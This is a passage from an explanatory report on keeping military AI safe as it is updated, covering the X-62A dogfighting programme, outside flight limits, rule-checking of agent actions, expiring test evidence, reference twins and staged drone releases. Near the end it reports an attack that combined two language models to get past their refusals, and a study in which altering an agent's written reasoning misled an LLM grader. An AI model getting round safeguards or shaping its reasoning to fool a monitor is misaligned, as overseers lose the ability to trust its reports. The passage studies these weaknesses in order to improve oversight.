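The main objection to approving changes in advance is that the most urgent update in a war is often one that nobody foresaw. The plan in the table partly avoids this problem by allowing any new appearance of the same trucks, instead of listing particular patterns. But officials know less about what they are approving when the wording is broader.

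### The X-62A and its safety pilots

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California uses to test experimental flight software. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, used it in a programme to develop AI for close-range air combat. AI first flew the aircraft in December 2022. In September 2023 the AI flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles an hour.

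DARPA announced in April 2024 that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. An average of almost 5,000 lines per flight is rapid for software that controls a fighter. However, lines of code are a poor measure of retraining, which can alter all of a model's behaviour without changing any code.

Safety pilots sat in the aircraft and could switch the AI off. According to DARPA, they did not need to during the dogfights. Wallin describes a safety pilot who kept switching off dogfighting software, apparently in the same programme, which suggests that other flights went less smoothly.

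Software separate from the AI also monitored the flight. If the aircraft went beyond preset limits, this software automatically disconnected the experimental controls and returned control to the pilot. Engineers could therefore replace the AI without proving again that these limits worked, as long as the new AI could not alter them.

This separation also makes approval easier. Before test flights at Edwards Air Force Base, where the school is, reviewers from outside a project examine its test plan and hazards, and more senior people must approve riskier tests. The reviewers can judge whether the limits and the pilots would keep a flight safe even if the AI behaved badly, which is much easier than predicting how each version will fly. DARPA's announcement does not explain how the reviewers handled each software change, so the programme is weak evidence of how quickly such changes can be approved.

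A test range leaves out much of what makes updating dangerous in war. The X-62A flew in controlled airspace against a known opponent who followed training rules. It fired no live weapons, and the team could cancel a flight if a new version looked doubtful. Nobody jammed the aircraft or disguised targets, and the AI did not have to tell soldiers from civilians. Even if the software had never changed, 21 flights without an accident would be consistent with an accident rate of up to 13 per cent per flight, by the earlier formula for failure-free trials.

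### What outside limits can and cannot prevent

A drone could have similar limits on its area, altitude and time in flight. These reduce the harm a bad update can do without improving the model. Suppose one civilian vehicle a minute passes along a road, and the model wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, independently of one another. A drone that searches for an hour has a 45 per cent chance of flagging at least one. If the limit is ten minutes, the chance is about 10 per cent. If retraining doubles the model's error rate, the chance in ten minutes rises to 18 per cent, still well below the original model's 45 per cent in an hour.

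But the drone can still attack the wrong vehicle within those ten minutes. An aircraft's instruments can measure its altitude and speed without the AI, but no instrument can reliably distinguish an ambulance from an army truck. The main objection to relying on outside limits is that they work best for things a simple device can measure, and a recognition model's worst mistakes usually involve things such a device cannot measure.

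An enemy can also interfere with the measurements. If the drone relies on satellite navigation, false signals could make it calculate a position inside its boundary when it is over a village. A drone has no safety pilot to take over, so its designers have to choose a safe response in advance, such as flying home or landing in an empty field. Outside limits also require building and protecting this second system, and they will prevent some lawful attacks on targets just beyond the boundary.

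Richard and colleagues describe a comparable method for AI agents that work with software instead of flying. A checking program examines each action the agent proposes and blocks any that breaks a written rule, such as a rule that an officer must approve an order before it goes to a unit. In some designs, engineers prove mathematically before release that the rules are sound, so checking an action takes only a quick comparison.

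Other designs guarantee only a stated probability that the agent will follow a rule. An agent that ran 2,000 times a day and followed the rule on 99.9 per cent of runs could still break it twice a day. Engineers can also enforce only specific rules, such as "get approval before sending this order". Nobody can write a comparable check for whether a plan serves the commander's intent.

### Why test results for AI agents need an expiry date

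Richard and colleagues extracted their 240 testing practices from 26 documents, most of them American, British or NATO. They found that the practices depend on eight assumptions and that agents weaken all eight. The examples below are based on the scenarios in their study.

| What testers assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can sort possible behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | Two proposed transfers of units look alike, but one leaves the main attack unprotected |
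| They know what inputs the system will receive | The agent chooses which sensors and databases to consult |
| The system's connections stay the same | An ally's system joins the network after approval |
| Repeated trials sample the same stable process | Two staffs give it the same problem and get different plans |
| A result is valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory grows while its version number stays the same |
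| The goal stays fixed | It reorders priorities, and nobody can tell whether it has responded to news or misread its orders |
| Well-tested parts make a predictable whole | Three sound plans for supply, strikes and reconnaissance assume different timetables |
| A person can step in | It makes recommendations faster than an officer can check them |

These are inferences from published documents and about a dozen interviews. Richard and colleagues tested no agents and note that classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. For updating, the most important assumption is that a result stays valid until someone declares a change.

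The study first proposes making narrower claims. Testers probably cannot show that an agent is reliable for "command and control", but they might be able to show that it sorts ship sightings correctly in one sea area, using six named sources, and that its answers vary by no more than a stated amount between runs. To deal with the uncertainty that remains, Richard and colleagues propose defining the conditions under which evidence expires and making somebody responsible for the remaining risk.

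For the ship-tracking agent, a test result might expire after 30 days, or earlier if staff connected a seventh source or moved the agent to another sea. A named officer would then have to renew the approval based on new evidence, restrict the agent's use or switch it off. If no officer were named, an expired result could go unnoticed, as the old record of the school in Minab apparently did.

Another expiry condition could come from a "frozen reference twin", a copy of the agent that keeps the model, settings and starting memory it had when officials approved it. Testers regularly give the twin a sample of the real agent's recent inputs and compare the two sets of answers. Because the twin never changes, the comparison can reveal slow drift. A monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour might miss this drift, because the baseline would gradually shift too.

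If testers replayed 500 inputs a week and the two versions disagreed on 3 per cent of them, someone would have to examine 15 cases a week. They could not treat every disagreement as an error, because the real agent should have learned useful things that the twin has not. They would have to check whether the memory that caused each difference was true.

The twin takes few resources compared with renewing the approvals. A force with 50 agents and a 30-day limit would need about 600 renewals a year. At three working days each, these would occupy about eight testers full-time.

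The main objection is that nobody knows where to set the limits. Richard and colleagues themselves say a primary unresolved issue is how much a system's behaviour must change before a force should retest it or roll it back. If the limits are too strict, approvals will expire in the middle of operations and their owners will get used to signing renewals without reading them. A force could reduce the pressure to renew by letting an agent with an expired approval keep working in a restricted mode, such as displaying ship sightings without ranking them.

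### Releasing an update to a few drones first

Some evidence about an update can come only from using it. In a staged release, a force gives the update to a small group of drones, watches the results and then decides whether to give it to the rest. Commercial software companies do this routinely, so the method is mature, but they usually learn quickly when an update fails, and a force may not.

Suppose a force has 200 drones and gives a new model to 10 of them for three days. If each drone makes five attack decisions a day, the trial covers 150 decisions. A fault that affects one decision in 100 has a 78 per cent chance of appearing at least once, but a fault that affects one in 1,000 has only a 14 per cent chance. Even if the fault appears, the crew may not realise that the drone has hit the wrong vehicle. The main objection to relying on staged release is therefore that it is much better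 at catching updates that make a drone useless than updates that make it slightly more dangerous.

Releasing an update in stages also has a drawback in wartime that developers of medical and commercial software seldom face. The other 190 drones spend three more days with a model that the enemy may have learned to defeat. If a drone from the first group crashes intact, the enemy can start studying the new model before most units have received it. Neighbouring units will also run different versions for a while.

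To reduce the danger, a force could first run the new model alongside the old one on the same video, with only the old one controlling the drone. Testers would later examine the cases where the two disagreed. The new model's mistakes could not cause an attack during the trial, and in principle every drone could take part. However, many cheap drones have processors too weak to run both models at once, and drones that fly only one attack would have to transmit their results before impact.

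### Assurance cases that renew themselves

All these methods produce evidence, and somebody has to keep track of which claims it supports. In a continuous assurance case, software does part of this work. Engineers record which tests support each claim about a system and which components those tests depend on. When a component changes, the software marks the affected claims as out of date, reruns the tests it can, and restores a claim if the new results meet the pass marks.

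For a drone, the claims might be that it stays within its area, stops on command, attacks only approved types of truck and has a crew who understand its weaknesses. Retraining the recognition model would not affect the evidence for the first two claims if separate software enforced those limits. Software could renew the evidence about truck types by running the new model on withheld images, but a person would have to brief the crew and check that they had understood.

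The method is not ready for weapons. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, argues that armed forces can adapt engineering methods from civilian industries such as carmaking. Its timetable puts the first demonstrations of incremental certification, in which a change does not require recertifying the whole system, between 2027 and 2029. Trials of the full process under realistic operational conditions would follow by 2030. fortiss has an interest in the work because it offers to build the demonstrators, so it has little reason to understate the methods' progress.

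Most of the work is in recording the connections and keeping them accurate. Someone must also collect and label the withheld images, because the software can rerun a test but cannot check whether the test still reflects conditions in the war. The software could therefore renew an assurance case every week using pictures of trucks that the enemy repainted months ago.

A more basic objection is that the software retests only the claims that engineers have linked to a change, and engineers may have missed a connection between components. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two language models each complied with fewer than 3 per cent of an attacker's harmful requests, but 43 per cent of attempts succeeded when the attacker combined the models. An automatic system that checked each model separately would have renewed both approvals.

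Agents are also harder to check automatically, because their tasks often have no single correct answer. Developers increasingly use a second language model to grade them. In one study that Richard and colleagues describe, changing only an agent's written reasoning, and not its actions, raised the grader's rate of false positives by up to 90 per cent. They conclude that such graders are better suited to finding cases for people to examine than to certifying a system. On that advice, a person would still have to renew the claim that an agent's plans are sound, although software could renew the claim that a drone respects its boundary.
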